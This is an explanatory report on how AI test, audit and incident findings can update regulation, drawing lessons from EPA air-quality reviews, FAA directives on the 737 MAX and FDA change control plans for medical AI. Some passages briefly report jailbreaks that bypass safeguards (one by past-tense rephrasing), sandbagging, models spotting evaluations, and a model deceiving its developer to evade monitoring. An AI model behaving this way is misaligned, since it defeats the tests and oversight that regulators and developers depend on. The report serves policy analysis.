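# How the Results of Technical Verification Change the Rules for Controlling AI

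## What the rules govern and how a test result can reach them

AI controls are the technical and organisational measures that keep an AI system within set bounds. Laws in the European Union and California now require some developers to manage their systems' risks or to publish how they do so. Regulators rely on tests, audits and incident reports to check whether the controls work. Controls and the ways around them change in months, while most rules take years to change, so a rule can end up requiring a control that no longer works or leaving out one that does.

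One control measure is a classifier, a smaller AI system that inspects requests and outputs and can block a request for help with a weapon. A bank can require an employee to approve every payment before an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks with software tools) sends it. An operator can keep a switch that stops the system mid-task. Developers layer such measures because no single one is reliable, and some layers are outside the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a synthesis of research for policymakers, includes restrictions on the reagents for a biological attack among them. Automated vehicles are different because the AI is itself the control system. It steers and brakes, so a rule about control is a rule about how well it drives.

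The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests developers' safeguards and helps to improve them. Its testers look for a "universal jailbreak", a general technique for getting a model to do what its safeguards should block. Computer Weekly reports that the time they needed to find one rose from minutes to several hours over a few generations of models. Yet the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that every system they tested still had some way round its protections. A rule based on good practice at the start of that period would have set too low a standard by the end.

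The numbers in rules go out of date too. Many laws attach duties to a compute threshold, the amount of training computation above which a model counts as powerful enough to regulate. But developers can now raise a model's abilities by using more computation when it answers, as Bengio and colleagues point out, and a training threshold does not count that extra computation. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) criticised thresholds based on training compute alone and stressed the need to keep updating them.

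### Four kinds of verification result

A verification result is a finding about an AI system or its controls that someone else can check. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) uses "verification" more narrowly, to mean confirming a specific claim such as a training-compute figure, and uses "evaluation" for measuring a system's properties. The term covers both here because regulators need both.

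A capability test measures what a model can do. For *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), AISI gave models cybersecurity tasks such as reverse engineering, timed or estimated how long each would take a human expert, and calculated the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. A regulator can learn from this that a capability exists and roughly how fast it is growing. It is much harder to establish that a model lacks a capability. In experiments, models have sometimes done worse under evaluation than elsewhere, a pattern researchers call sandbagging, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish a test from real use. A test can also be too easy to measure the limit of a model's ability, as when Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks in AISI's set every time. Finally, a result applies only to the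 version of the model that was tested. A later version of Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that no model had finished before.

Good test scores are weak evidence of how a model will behave in use. *The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) lists leakage among the reasons. A model whose training data included the test questions scores well on the test but performs poorly in practice. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, language models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores barely differed from those of more reliable models.

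Safeguard tests check whether a control holds under attack. One working jailbreak proves that the control can be bypassed, but a week of failed attempts shows only that those testers, with those methods, did not find a way past it in that time. They may have missed a simple attack, since researchers have got past safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense. A regulator can therefore conclude with some confidence that a control fails, but can say that it holds only against a stated amount of testing effort.

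An audit examines the company itself. It can establish whether a developer follows its own safety policy, how it protects its models from theft, and what it does with systems that it uses internally and never releases. Testing the public product would reveal none of this. What an auditor can conclude depends on access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that most outside evaluators have had no access to developers' live internal systems; METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, piloted the first assessment from inside a company in March 2026. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They judge that the top two levels are not yet feasible. They also warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks, and want findings to lapse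 automatically once the assumptions behind them fail. The Illinois law SB 315 requires large developers to commission an independent audit once a year, so an audit's findings may no longer hold for much of the time before the next one.

Incident investigations start from an event that has already happened, often one that no tester thought to try. They can establish causes if the evidence survives, which *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) lists as activity logs, system documentation and access, and information about the tools an agent used. They are a poor guide to how common a problem is. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Unlike mature high-risk industries, AI also has no widely used system for recording near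 misses. The count of incidents also depends on how the law defines them. The EU AI Act's "serious incident" requires harm that has occurred, while California's definition includes some events that precede harm, such as a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that raises catastrophic risk.

### From a measurement to a new rule

A feedback link is the route from a verification result to a change in a rule. It has five steps: measurement, report, trigger, decision and new rule. Suppose a rule requires a certain classifier. Testers find a way past it (measurement) and tell the regulator (report). Under the rule, the regulator must review the requirement if any bypass is found within a day's work (trigger). The regulator concludes that the classifier is not enough (decision) and requires continuous monitoring as well (new rule).

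Different parties can carry out each step, and a test result can fail to reach the rules at any of them. Developers, government institutes, outside evaluators and users can all take measurements if the terms of access allow it. Ho and colleagues describe a law school that nearly signed a licence for a generative AI product that would have barred it from conducting any "test or review" of the system; last-minute negotiation removed the clause. Reporting falls mostly to developers because they hold most of the information and much of it is proprietary. Reporting can be quick where a law sets a deadline. The EU AI Act allows between 2 and 15 days to report a serious incident, depending on the harm.

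A trigger is the condition that obliges or allows an authority to act, and a legislature can fix it in advance or leave it to judgement. Companies have also set triggers for themselves through "if-then commitments", in which a developer promises stronger safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability, such as meaningfully helping novices to build a biological weapon. In 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models had crossed such a line, and applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution. Under these commitments the company measures, judges and decides, and changes only its own conduct. Government testing also often changes only the developer's conduct. Brundage and colleagues report that AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found safety problems before release and that developers then fixed them. Such fixes are valuable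 and fast, but they don't change the rule for the next developer.

The decision may lie with an agency, a minister, a court or a legislature. An agency that must judge its own rule has reasons to avoid the job. In *Environmental Regulation Going Retro* (2016), Wiener and Ribeiro examined how US authorities review existing environmental rules, which presidents and statutes had told them to do for decades. They found six reviews that the Environmental Protection Agency had completed between August 2011 and January 2016 under a law meant to protect small businesses. In all six, the agency concluded that the rule was still needed. Only one review added any analysis to the original forecast, and none checked whether that forecast had come true. Wiener and Ribeiro blame missing data, the difficulty of working out what would have happened without the rule, and how awkward it is for an agency to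 expose its own mistakes. They suggest giving part of the work to an outside body, though they concede that the agency usually knows its rule best.

### Which rules can change quickly

The last step depends on what kind of rule has to change. The speeds below are rough.

| What changes | Who can change it | Reach | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| An order about one product | A regulator or minister with existing powers | One system or company | Days to weeks |
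| A number in an annex | An executive body, where the legislature has delegated the power | Every system in the class | Months |
| A technical standard or code | A standards body, or a regulator working with industry and experts | Whoever follows it, or everyone if a law makes it binding | Months to years |
| A statute | The legislature | Everyone under the law, including the regulators who hold the other powers | Usually years |

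Rules that can be issued faster mostly cover less. An order can stop a dangerous product within a week, but it does not apply to an identical product from another company. Legal force also varies. Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) observe in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* that voluntary guidance can explain a practice in more detail than a binding law and still carry no penalty. The ranking is not strict, because a statute can create a duty and leave its working details to later rules. The EU AI Act depends in part on technical standards that are still unfinished, so a slow standard can delay the effect of a statute that has already passed.

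### The arithmetic of delay

The lag is the time from the first sign of a problem to the moment the changed rule applies. If a capability doubles every *d* months, it doubles *L/d* times during a lag of *L* months, so by the time the new rule applies it has grown by a factor of

2^(*L/d*).

If capability doubles every six months (*d* = 6), it doubles four times during a 24-month lag, growing by a factor of 16. During a one-month lag, it grows by a factor of about 1.12. If capability is measured by the length of task that a model can finish alone, a factor of 16 is the difference between half an hour and a full working day.

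These figures are illustrative, but measured doubling times are of the same order. AISI put the doubling time for cybersecurity tasks at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. For software tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives about 7 months from 2019 to 2025, and AISI calculates 4.2 months from METR's results since late 2024.

| Basis for *d* | *d* (months) | Growth in 1 month | In 12 months | In 24 months |
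|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber, November 2025 | 8 | 1.09 | 2.8 | 8 |
| METR, software, 2019–2025 | 7 | 1.10 | 3.3 | 11 |
| Illustration | 6 | 1.12 | 4 | 16 |
| AISI, cyber, February 2026 | 4.7 | 1.16 | 5.9 | 34 |
| AISI, from METR's software data | 4.2 | 1.18 | 7.2 | 53 |

Because *d* is in the exponent, a modest revision of it changes the growth factor a lot over a long lag and very little over a short one. The factor for a 24-month lag rose from 8 to 34 between AISI's two estimates, which are three months apart. To keep growth below a factor of *k*, a regulator must keep *L* under *d* × log₂ *k*. Keeping the capability from doubling before the rule catches up therefore requires a lag shorter than *d*, which is under five months on the February figure.

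The formula assumes steady exponential growth, but AISI says its own curve is neither a prediction nor a fixed law, and two models released after February beat both of its trends. The factor measures how far the system has moved from the one that produced the evidence. A sixteenfold increase in task length does not mean sixteen times the danger, since safeguards may improve over the same months.

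### Adaptive regulation and legal certainty

Adaptive regulation is designed to be revised as evidence and technology change, so it can follow test results, loosening useless requirements as well as tightening weak ones. The main objection to making every rule this easy to change concerns legal certainty, the principle that people should be able to know their obligations in advance. A company that spends a year building a monitoring system to satisfy a rule loses much of that investment if the rule changes. Officials who can rewrite requirements at will can also do so to favour or punish a particular firm. Another objection is the risk of capture, in which regulation comes to serve the interests of the firms it regulates. Every revision gives firms another chance to lobby, and those with the most at stake also hold most of the data.

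Fixed rules, by contrast, let companies plan ahead and courts apply them consistently, and they give lobbyists fewer openings. But they become outdated as the technology changes, which also makes them less certain, because firms must guess whether anyone will enforce an obsolete rule. Broad wording helps somewhat, since a duty to maintain "adequate safeguards" can cover a control that nobody has invented yet, though it leaves open what counts as adequate. Broad wording cannot, however, fix a law whose basic categories no longer fit the technology, which is why EU legislators had to rewrite the draft AI Act after ChatGPT appeared.

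Much of the disagreement is about whether any change does damage or only unpredictable change. If only unpredictable change does, a legislature can let a rule's content change under a fixed procedure, with a statute that specifies which number may change, on what evidence, by whose decision and with how much notice. Planned adaptation goes further by committing in advance to re-examine a rule and systematically gathering new evidence for the review. This would also ease what Bengio and colleagues call the evidence dilemma, in which acting early risks entrenching measures that do not work and waiting for proof leaves people exposed. Acting early is less risky when a mistake is easy to undo. But somebody has to carry out the review, and the record that Wiener and Ribeiro describe gives little reason to assume that a written obligation is enough to make that happen.

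## Air quality and aviation: US programmes built to revise their own rules

A few US programmes do revise their rules as evidence comes in, although most official promises to do so have produced little. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, searched the federal government for such programmes, mainly in environmental, health and safety regulation. Their first eleven candidates came from a summary of what nearly 40 agencies reported after President George H. W. Bush gave them 90 days in 1992 to examine their existing rules. Lawyers, officials and others suggested twelve more, and nine government-wide initiatives, such as presidential orders to review old rules, brought the total to 32.

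Each candidate had to pass two tests. The first, authenticity, required that the agency had carried out the initiative and that it involved the substance of rules rather than, for example, reporting requirements. More than half failed this test. Six of the failures were promises to review rules every two, three or five years, which the researchers could not confirm anyone had kept. The second test, relevance, required a programme to have both parts of planned adaptation, the commitment to review and the new evidence.

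Some programmes gathered evidence but did not use it to revise their rules, a failing that McCray and colleagues call "learning without changing". Their example is the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which studied the effects of its past highway safety rules and published a series of reports. The staff they interviewed knew of no case in which the agency had used the studies to adjust a rule, and nothing obliged it to do so. Other agencies altered or scrapped rules without a concerted attempt to find out what the rules had achieved, which McCray and colleagues call "changing without learning".

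Five programmes passed both tests, covering air pollution limits, aviation safety, the monitoring of drugs after approval, and nutrition standards for people and for animals. Five is probably an undercount, since the search was informal and its designers expected to find others. The count also includes the drug programme, which they describe as a weak form of the idea. In all five, the people who assess the evidence are separate from those who decide on the rule. The pressure to adapt also came from outside the regulator, usually from Congress. Officials gave understandable reasons for not volunteering: a rule that may soon change is harder to enforce, a reversal can look like weakness, and budgets barely cover writing new rules.

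### How an air quality limit changes

The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to limit the concentration of six common pollutants in outdoor air. In 1977 Congress added a requirement that the agency complete a "thorough review" of the science and the limits by the end of 1980 and every five years after that, and revise them where appropriate.

EPA scientists start a review by summarising the research on a pollutant's health effects, and other staff then write a paper setting out the policy options. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, a body of outside experts that Congress created in 1977, checks both documents and recommends whether to change the limit. *Particulate Matter Air Quality Standards* (Esworthy, 2005) describes seven core members, joined by consultants with expertise in the pollutant under review. For many years the committee signed a "closure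 letter" only once it was convinced that the documents reflected the state of the science, but its chairman ended that practice in 2005.

The EPA Administrator, a political appointee, proposes a limit, takes public comments, then decides on and issues the final rule. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court for Washington, explains in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2026) that the limit must protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety" and that the Administrator may not weigh the cost. An Administrator who departs from the committee's advice in any important respect must explain why in writing.

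The annual limit on fine particles shows how much room that leaves. The figures below, in micrograms per cubic metre, come from the court's ruling, EPA's *Timeline of Particulate Matter (PM) National Ambient Air Quality Standards (NAAQS)* and Esworthy's report for Congress, *Air Quality* (2015).

| Decision | Years since the last one | Committee's advice | Annual limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 9 | 13 to 14 | 15 (kept) |
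| December 2012 | 6 | 11 to 13 | 12 |
| December 2020 | 8 | No consensus | 12 (kept) |
| March 2024 | 3 | Majority 8 to 10, minority 10 to 11 | 9 |

In 2006 the Administrator kept a limit that the committee wanted to lower, and in 2009 a court sent the decision back for reconsideration. The 2020 and 2024 decisions differed partly because new studies had appeared. One of the two experts who served on both panels first supported the limit of 12 and later found it inadequate. But the two Administrators also read the studies differently. In 2020 the Administrator looked at the average of the pollution levels in the main US studies, 13.5, which was above the existing limit. In 2024 the new Administrator set the limit just below the lowest average level in any key study, which was 9.3. Because the science and the policy decision are in separate documents, outsiders can see how much of the change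 came from each.

### From soot to fine particles

The reviews also changed what EPA measured. Its first particle limits, in 1971, covered total suspended particles, and the monitors collected anything up to about 45 micrometres across. Later studies linked the harm most strongly to smaller particles, so EPA switched in 1987 to particles under 10 micrometres and added a limit for those under 2.5 in 1997. If the reviews could only have changed the level of the limit, EPA might have kept tightening a limit on the wrong particles. A compute threshold for AI could also be based on the wrong measure.

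To supply evidence for these reviews, Congress has funded research specifically on particles since the 1998 budget year, including $62 million for 2005, and the National Academy of Sciences advised EPA on which gaps to fill. McCray and colleagues describe a ten-year programme aimed at the coming reviews and consider it the fullest example of planned adaptation they found. By 2005, according to Esworthy, the new work had largely confirmed EPA's earlier conclusions but had also raised questions about the methods of some studies.

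Other pollutants may not attract as much funding as particles. When the White House budget office added up the estimated benefits of all US regulation, clean air rules accounted for about three-quarters of the total, and one analyst attributed 90% of those clean air benefits to controlling particles. *Planning Adaptive Risk Regulation* (2016), a conference report from the International Risk Governance Council, records the engineer Granger Morgan's view that research is often the weaker part of adaptive systems, including EPA's air quality reviews.

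### Deadlines that depend on lawsuits

The first three intervals in the table exceed the five years the law allows. A lawsuit determined the timing of the 2012 decision. The review of the 2006 limits was already overdue in February 2012, when two campaign groups and a coalition of eleven states sued. A court ordered EPA to propose a rule by 14 June, and the agency then agreed to finish by 14 December. The Administrator signed the final rule that day.

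After EPA sets a new air quality limit, it must list the areas that exceed it, and the states must then write plans to comply. For the 1997 fine-particle limit, this took much longer than the review. More than 100 plaintiffs challenged the 1997 standards, and the litigation lasted until 2001. EPA published its list of areas in January 2005, and the states had until 2008 to submit plans. The deadline for meeting the limit was 2010, 13 years after EPA set it, with a possible five-year extension.

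The programme is now under strain at nearly every step. In January 2025 the new Trump administration dismissed the whole advisory committee (E&E News, *Zeldin rebuilds Science Advisory Board*); the Biden administration had also replaced its members in 2021. Academics have traditionally made up most of the panel, but the members appointed in March 2026 include industry representatives and no academic researchers (Reilly and Guillén 2026, *Zeldin skips over academics for influential EPA advisory panel*). The law separates scientific advice from the policy decision, but that separation depends on whom the Administrator appoints as advisers.

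In November 2025 EPA asked the appeals court to strike down its own 2024 limit. It argued that the law required a thorough review before any revision, including an early one, and that in 2024 it had only updated the parts of the science most relevant to the change. The court refused in June 2026, reasoning that requiring a full review every time would prevent EPA from reacting promptly to new science. *D.C. Circuit Upholds EPA's 2024 Fine Particulate Matter Standard* (Vargas, 2026) concludes that the ruling reaffirms the agency's power to revise limits more quickly. In August 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce and other industry groups asked the Supreme Court to review the decision, as *Industry asks Supreme Court to scuttle Biden soot standards* (Chemnick, 2026) reports. A court in California has also ordered EPA to list, by 6 February 2027, the areas that breach the 2024 limit, according to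 *Court Orders EPA to Implement National Soot Standard* (2026), an announcement by the campaign group Center for Biological Diversity.

The five-year duty has largely stopped working for the other five pollutants. Jenner & Block's *NAAQS* (2026), a law firm's survey from April, lists all five reviews as overdue. EPA last reviewed carbon monoxide in 2011 and lead in 2016. Campaign groups would normally sue, but they have held off because they expect this administration to reach a result they would dislike. A deadline that private plaintiffs enforce works only while someone who can sue wants the review.

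### How aviation acts on a fault

Aviation safety has no fixed schedule for reviewing its rules. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves each aircraft design by issuing a type certificate, after the manufacturer has shown through analysis and tests that the design meets the safety rules. If an aircraft crashes, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) sends a team to find out why. McCray and colleagues consider this planned adaptation because the government pays for the investigators before anyone knows what they will have to investigate.

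The NTSB used to be part of the Department of Transportation, which also houses the FAA. In 1974 cargo doors failed in flight on some DC-10 airliners, and critics charged that the manufacturer, the FAA and the White House had resisted the board's recommendations for fixing them. Congress made the board independent the next year. FAA staff can still help with an investigation but may not take part in deciding the probable cause. The board also studies near misses, so it does not have to wait for a crash to investigate.

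However, it can only recommend changes, and authorities across all forms of transport have carried out more than 80% of its recommendations. For aircraft already in service, the FAA's main instrument is the airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or operate a type of aircraft in a particular way. To issue one, the FAA must find an unsafe condition in a product and judge that the same condition is likely to exist or develop in others of the same design. The directive sets a deadline, after which an operator may not fly an aircraft that does not comply. By contrast, the owner of a recalled vehicle is generally free to keep driving it. The FAA normally proposes a directive and takes comments before issuing it, but it can skip that step in an emergency.

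### The Boeing 737 MAX

A directive for the 737 MAX arrived quickly but helped little because it addressed the wrong problem. Boeing had added flight-control software called MCAS, which adjusted the aircraft's tail to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time, so a single faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly.

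| Date | Event | Days since first crash |
|---|---|---|
| 29 October 2018 | Lion Air Flight 610 crashes, killing 189 people | 0 |
| 7 November 2018 | FAA emergency directive 2018-23-51 requires new instructions for pilots | 9 |
| 10 March 2019 | Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashes, killing 157 people | 132 |
| 13 March 2019 | FAA grounds the aircraft | 135 |
| 6 August 2020 | FAA publishes a proposed directive on the software | 647 |
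| 18 November 2020 | FAA issues directive 2020-24-02 and lifts the grounding | 751 |
| 29 December 2020 | First US passenger flight since the grounding | 792 |

The first directive gave airlines three days to add a procedure to the flight manual telling pilots how to respond if the tail moved on its own. It did not change the software or mention MCAS by name. In December 2018 an FAA analysis estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime without a fix. The agency still let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software, relying on pilots to manage the fault in the meantime. The analysis had identified a serious risk, but the agency's decision rested on an assumption about pilots that the second crash disproved.

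The same assumption had gone into the original approval. The NTSB reported in September 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the movement of the tail, but had not simulated the failed sensor that would cause it, so the pilots in those tests never faced the confusing alarms that the real crews did. Boeing employees also did much of the checking, because the FAA authorises some of them to approve work on its behalf. An international panel of aviation regulators found in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Although the United States had separated accident investigation from the regulator in 1975, verification before an accident still depended heavily on the manufacturer.

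The final directive was far more thorough. It required airlines to install software that compared both sensors and would no longer push the nose down repeatedly. Airlines also had to reroute some wiring, test the sensors, and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service. In December 2020 Congress tightened the FAA's control over delegated approvals but did not end delegation. In September 2025 the FAA again allowed Boeing to issue the final safety certificates for some new 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, a power it had withdrawn for the MAX in 2019 and for the 787 in 2022.

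Directives can fix software much faster than this. On 30 October 2025 an Airbus A320 flown by JetBlue suddenly lost height. Airbus found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data in the flight-control computers, and identified this as the likely cause. The European regulator issued an emergency directive on 28 November, and the FAA followed. About 6,000 aircraft worldwide needed a fix, and airlines completed most of the work within days, largely by reinstalling an earlier version of the software. Boeing had no safe earlier version of MCAS to return to, so it had to write and certify a new one.

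### Rules for a technology that outruns its review

A five-year cycle is too slow for frontier AI. At AISI's February 2026 doubling time of 4.7 months, the lag formula gives about 7,000-fold growth between reviews. The trend is unlikely to hold for that long, but even a much slower one would leave the rule badly out of date.

Reviewing more often would remove only part of the delay in changing a rule. EPA announced the early revision of its particle limit in June 2021 and published the updated science 11 months later, in May 2022. The remaining steps, including advice, public comment and the decision itself, took another 22 months, and the final rule came in March 2024. An AI regulator that copied this process with faster tests would still be slow unless it also shortened the later steps, for instance by agreeing in advance what a given test result should lead to.

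Another difficulty is that test results for an AI model lose much of their relevance once the developer replaces the model, whereas evidence about air pollution remains useful. Fine particles affect the lungs as they did in 1997, so each review can build on the studies behind the last one. Some findings about AI should last longer, such as how reliably human supervisors notice a system's mistakes, and these would be a better subject for a long research programme like the one on particles.

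Aviation's approach fits AI more closely because it responds to events instead of waiting for a scheduled date. A directive also relies on aircraft of one design sharing the same faults, and identical copies of an AI model are even more likely to share them. If a jailbreak works on one copy, it will usually work on the rest. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can change every copy at once, and the A320 case suggests that regulators should want a tested earlier version ready to restore. Models that anyone can download cannot be fixed this way, because there is no register of their operators and no way to take every copy out of service.

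Aircraft designs also stay in service for decades, so a finding from one crash stays useful for a long time, but an AI developer may have replaced the faulty model before investigators finish. More seriously, aviation learned about MCAS from two crashes that killed 346 people, and the most severe harms that AI regulators worry about could be far larger the first time they occur. If regulators copied the airworthiness directive without aviation's attention to near misses, they would have to wait for an accident before correcting the rules.

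To make reluctant regulators review their rules without a lawsuit, Morgan suggested "sunset" dates, on which a rule expires unless the authorities renew it. These would also help with outdated requirements that nobody gets round to removing. Morgan's example was the extra metal that regulators required in cast parts when casting was poorly understood, and still require now that it is better understood. But a rule with a sunset date lapses if officials do nothing. If EPA's limits had expired on schedule, the five reviews now overdue would have left the country with no federal limits on those pollutants.

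## Medical AI: changes approved in advance if they pass agreed tests

For some medical software, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorises changes in advance, provided they pass agreed tests. The manufacturer writes a "predetermined change control plan" (PCCP) stating which changes it intends to make, how it will test each one and what score counts as a pass. FDA reviews the plan together with the product. Once FDA has authorised both, the manufacturer can release any change that the plan covers and that passes the tests, without a new application.

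The FDA regulates much diagnostic software as a medical device. The number of authorised devices that use AI grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to over 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*. Manufacturers can often improve such software by retraining it on new patient data, but a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs a new application. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025) found a median of 162 days between application and authorisation for the 168 AI devices they counted in 2024 (*Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*).

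### The legal basis

FDA proposed the idea in a discussion paper in April 2019, and Congress wrote it into law in December 2022 as section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 360e-4). Under that section, a manufacturer needs no new application for a change that is consistent with an approved plan. FDA may require the plan to include performance requirements, labelling, and a duty to give notice if the device does not work as intended.

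Most AI devices reach the US market after their manufacturers show that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device, called the predicate. Under the statute, only the version that FDA reviewed can be a predicate, so a competitor cannot rely on a version that the original manufacturer has since changed under its plan. Without this limit, a competitor could base its equivalence claim on a device that had accumulated a series of small changes before FDA had examined the result.

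FDA's current guidance on writing a plan is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which replaced the December 2024 version. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may take another approach that satisfies the law.

### What a plan contains

A plan starts by describing the modifications. FDA recommends that it include a limited number of specific changes, with a reason for each. A manufacturer might plan to retrain the model for better accuracy, accept images from another make of scanner, or improve results for a group of patients it previously had too little data on. The plan must also explain how often the manufacturer expects to update the device, whether the updates will be automatic, and whether every copy will change in the same way or adapt to its own hospital. All the changes must keep the device within its intended use.

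The second part, the modification protocol, covers four matters for each change:

- **Data management:** how the manufacturer will collect new data, establish the right answer for each case (the "reference standard"), and keep test data away from the people training the model.
- **Retraining:** which parts of the model may change, and what prompts retraining, such as a certain amount of new data.
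- **Performance evaluation:** the measures, statistical tests and pass criteria.
- **Update procedures:** how the manufacturer will install the update, inform users, revise the label and monitor the device afterwards.

If an update does not meet its pass criteria and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record the failure and not implement the update. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan.

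The plan ends with an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of each change on its own and of all the changes together. If FDA is not satisfied with the plan, it can still authorise the device once the manufacturer withdraws the plan.

### One update that passes and two that do not

Suppose a program flags chest X-rays in which a feeding tube may be in the wrong place, so that a radiologist looks at those first. FDA uses a similar device as an example, but the numbers here are invented. Sensitivity is the share of misplaced tubes that the program flags, and specificity is the share of correctly placed tubes that it leaves unflagged. The plan allows the manufacturer to retrain the program on new X-rays if sensitivity remains at least 90% and specificity at least 85%. The manufacturer measures both on a locked test set of 200 X-rays with misplaced tubes and 800 with correctly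 placed ones, none of which it ever uses for training.

| Version | Misplaced tubes flagged | Correct tubes left unflagged | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 184 of 200 (92%) | 704 of 800 (88%) | Authorised by FDA |
| Update A | 188 of 200 (94%) | 712 of 800 (89%) | Passes, so the manufacturer may release it |
| Update B | 194 of 200 (97%) | 664 of 800 (83%) | Fails on specificity |

Update B catches ten more misplaced tubes than the original but raises 136 false alarms instead of 96. Some hospitals might welcome that trade-off, but the manufacturer cannot lower the floor after seeing the result. It would have to ask FDA to authorise either the new version or a revised plan.

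Suppose the manufacturer retrains the program to detect collapsed lungs as well, and the new function also scores 94% and 89%. The plan covers only feeding tubes, so this update needs a new application however well it performs. FDA reaches the same conclusion in its version of this example. A planned change can also need a new application if the manufacturer tests it differently from how the plan specifies. In another FDA example, a company retrains ventilator software as planned but needs a new application because it has to use a different reference standard from the one in its protocol.

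A real plan also has to allow for chance, because a measured sensitivity of 94% on 200 X-rays is consistent with a true sensitivity of roughly 90% to 97%. The plan should specify whether the required minimum applies to the measured score or to the lower end of that range.

### Few devices have a plan

*Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) identified 794 AI devices that FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, of which 43 (5.4%) had such a plan. Almarie and colleagues found a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (16.7%). The two counts are hard to reconcile, because 28 would be nearly two-thirds of the plans that Dabek and colleagues found over three years, but in both counts most devices had no plan. Dabek and colleagues suspect barriers that nobody has yet identified, while Almarie and colleagues suggest that manufacturers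 are unsure what FDA expects.

Outsiders can see only part of what these plans allow. Dabek and colleagues checked the public documents for 43 plans for four elements: a list of modifications, a protocol, a plan for notifying users and an impact assessment. The documents covered all four for 72% of the plans, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). A device's performance before any changes is often unclear too. In Almarie and colleagues' sample, only 29.2% of device summaries gave both sensitivity and specificity.

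Much less is known about how devices perform after an update. One published case is Fibresolve, which analyses chest scans to help diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Its manufacturer, IMVARIA, added a second model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a paper with authors from the company, compared the two versions on the same 300 patients. The new version had to achieve sensitivity above 30% and specificity above 80%, and be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the original on either measure.

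| Measure | Original | Update | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed, but it gave three more correct results among the 83 patients with the disease and three more among the 217 without it, a difference that could be chance. The result is good evidence that the update did not make the software much worse, but weak evidence that it made it better. The test also used stored scans, so it doesn't show how the new version performs on current patients.

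### Old test sets and small losses

The Fibresolve scans came from registries and trials that enrolled patients between 2005 and 2018, so even the newest were about eight years old when the paper appeared. Scanners, treatments and patients change, and a program can keep passing an old test while its performance in hospitals declines. FDA asks manufacturers how they will keep their data relevant and replace older cases. It also expects them to monitor devices in use, and *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices*, an FDA presentation (Paulsen, 2024), describes both monitoring and change plans as parts of the agency's approach. But the guidance leaves the extent of monitoring to each change plan, and a manufacturer that doesn't plan to monitor real-world performance may explain why it doesn't need to.

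Replacing the test set has a cost, because scores on different sets of patients are harder to compare. Keeping it creates another problem, since a manufacturer that tests many versions on the same cases may eventually pass by luck. In the feeding-tube example, a version with a true sensitivity of 87% would still score 90% or more about one time in eight. If the manufacturer tried five such versions and their errors were unrelated, the chance that at least one met the sensitivity floor would be about

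1 − (7/8)⁵ ≈ 0.49.

Versions of the same program tend to make the same mistakes, so the real chance would be lower, but it would still grow with each attempt. The FDA asks manufacturers that reuse test data how they will stop their developers from learning too much about the data.

Small losses can also add up when each update only has to be nearly as good as the last. If every update may lose one percentage point, ten updates can lose ten points without any of them failing its test. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) calls this "bio-creep". The paper compared simple approval policies, which do not necessarily limit the rate of wrong approvals, with policies that do. It also noted that FDA's 2019 proposal contained no specific design for the protocol.

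FDA's later guidance addresses much of this objection by having manufacturers compare each new version with both the original and the most recent one. If an update may be at most one point worse than the original, the total loss cannot exceed one point, however many updates follow, apart from errors in the tests. A fixed minimum score has a similar effect. But Fibresolve's 10-point margin still allows an update to be noticeably worse than the original.

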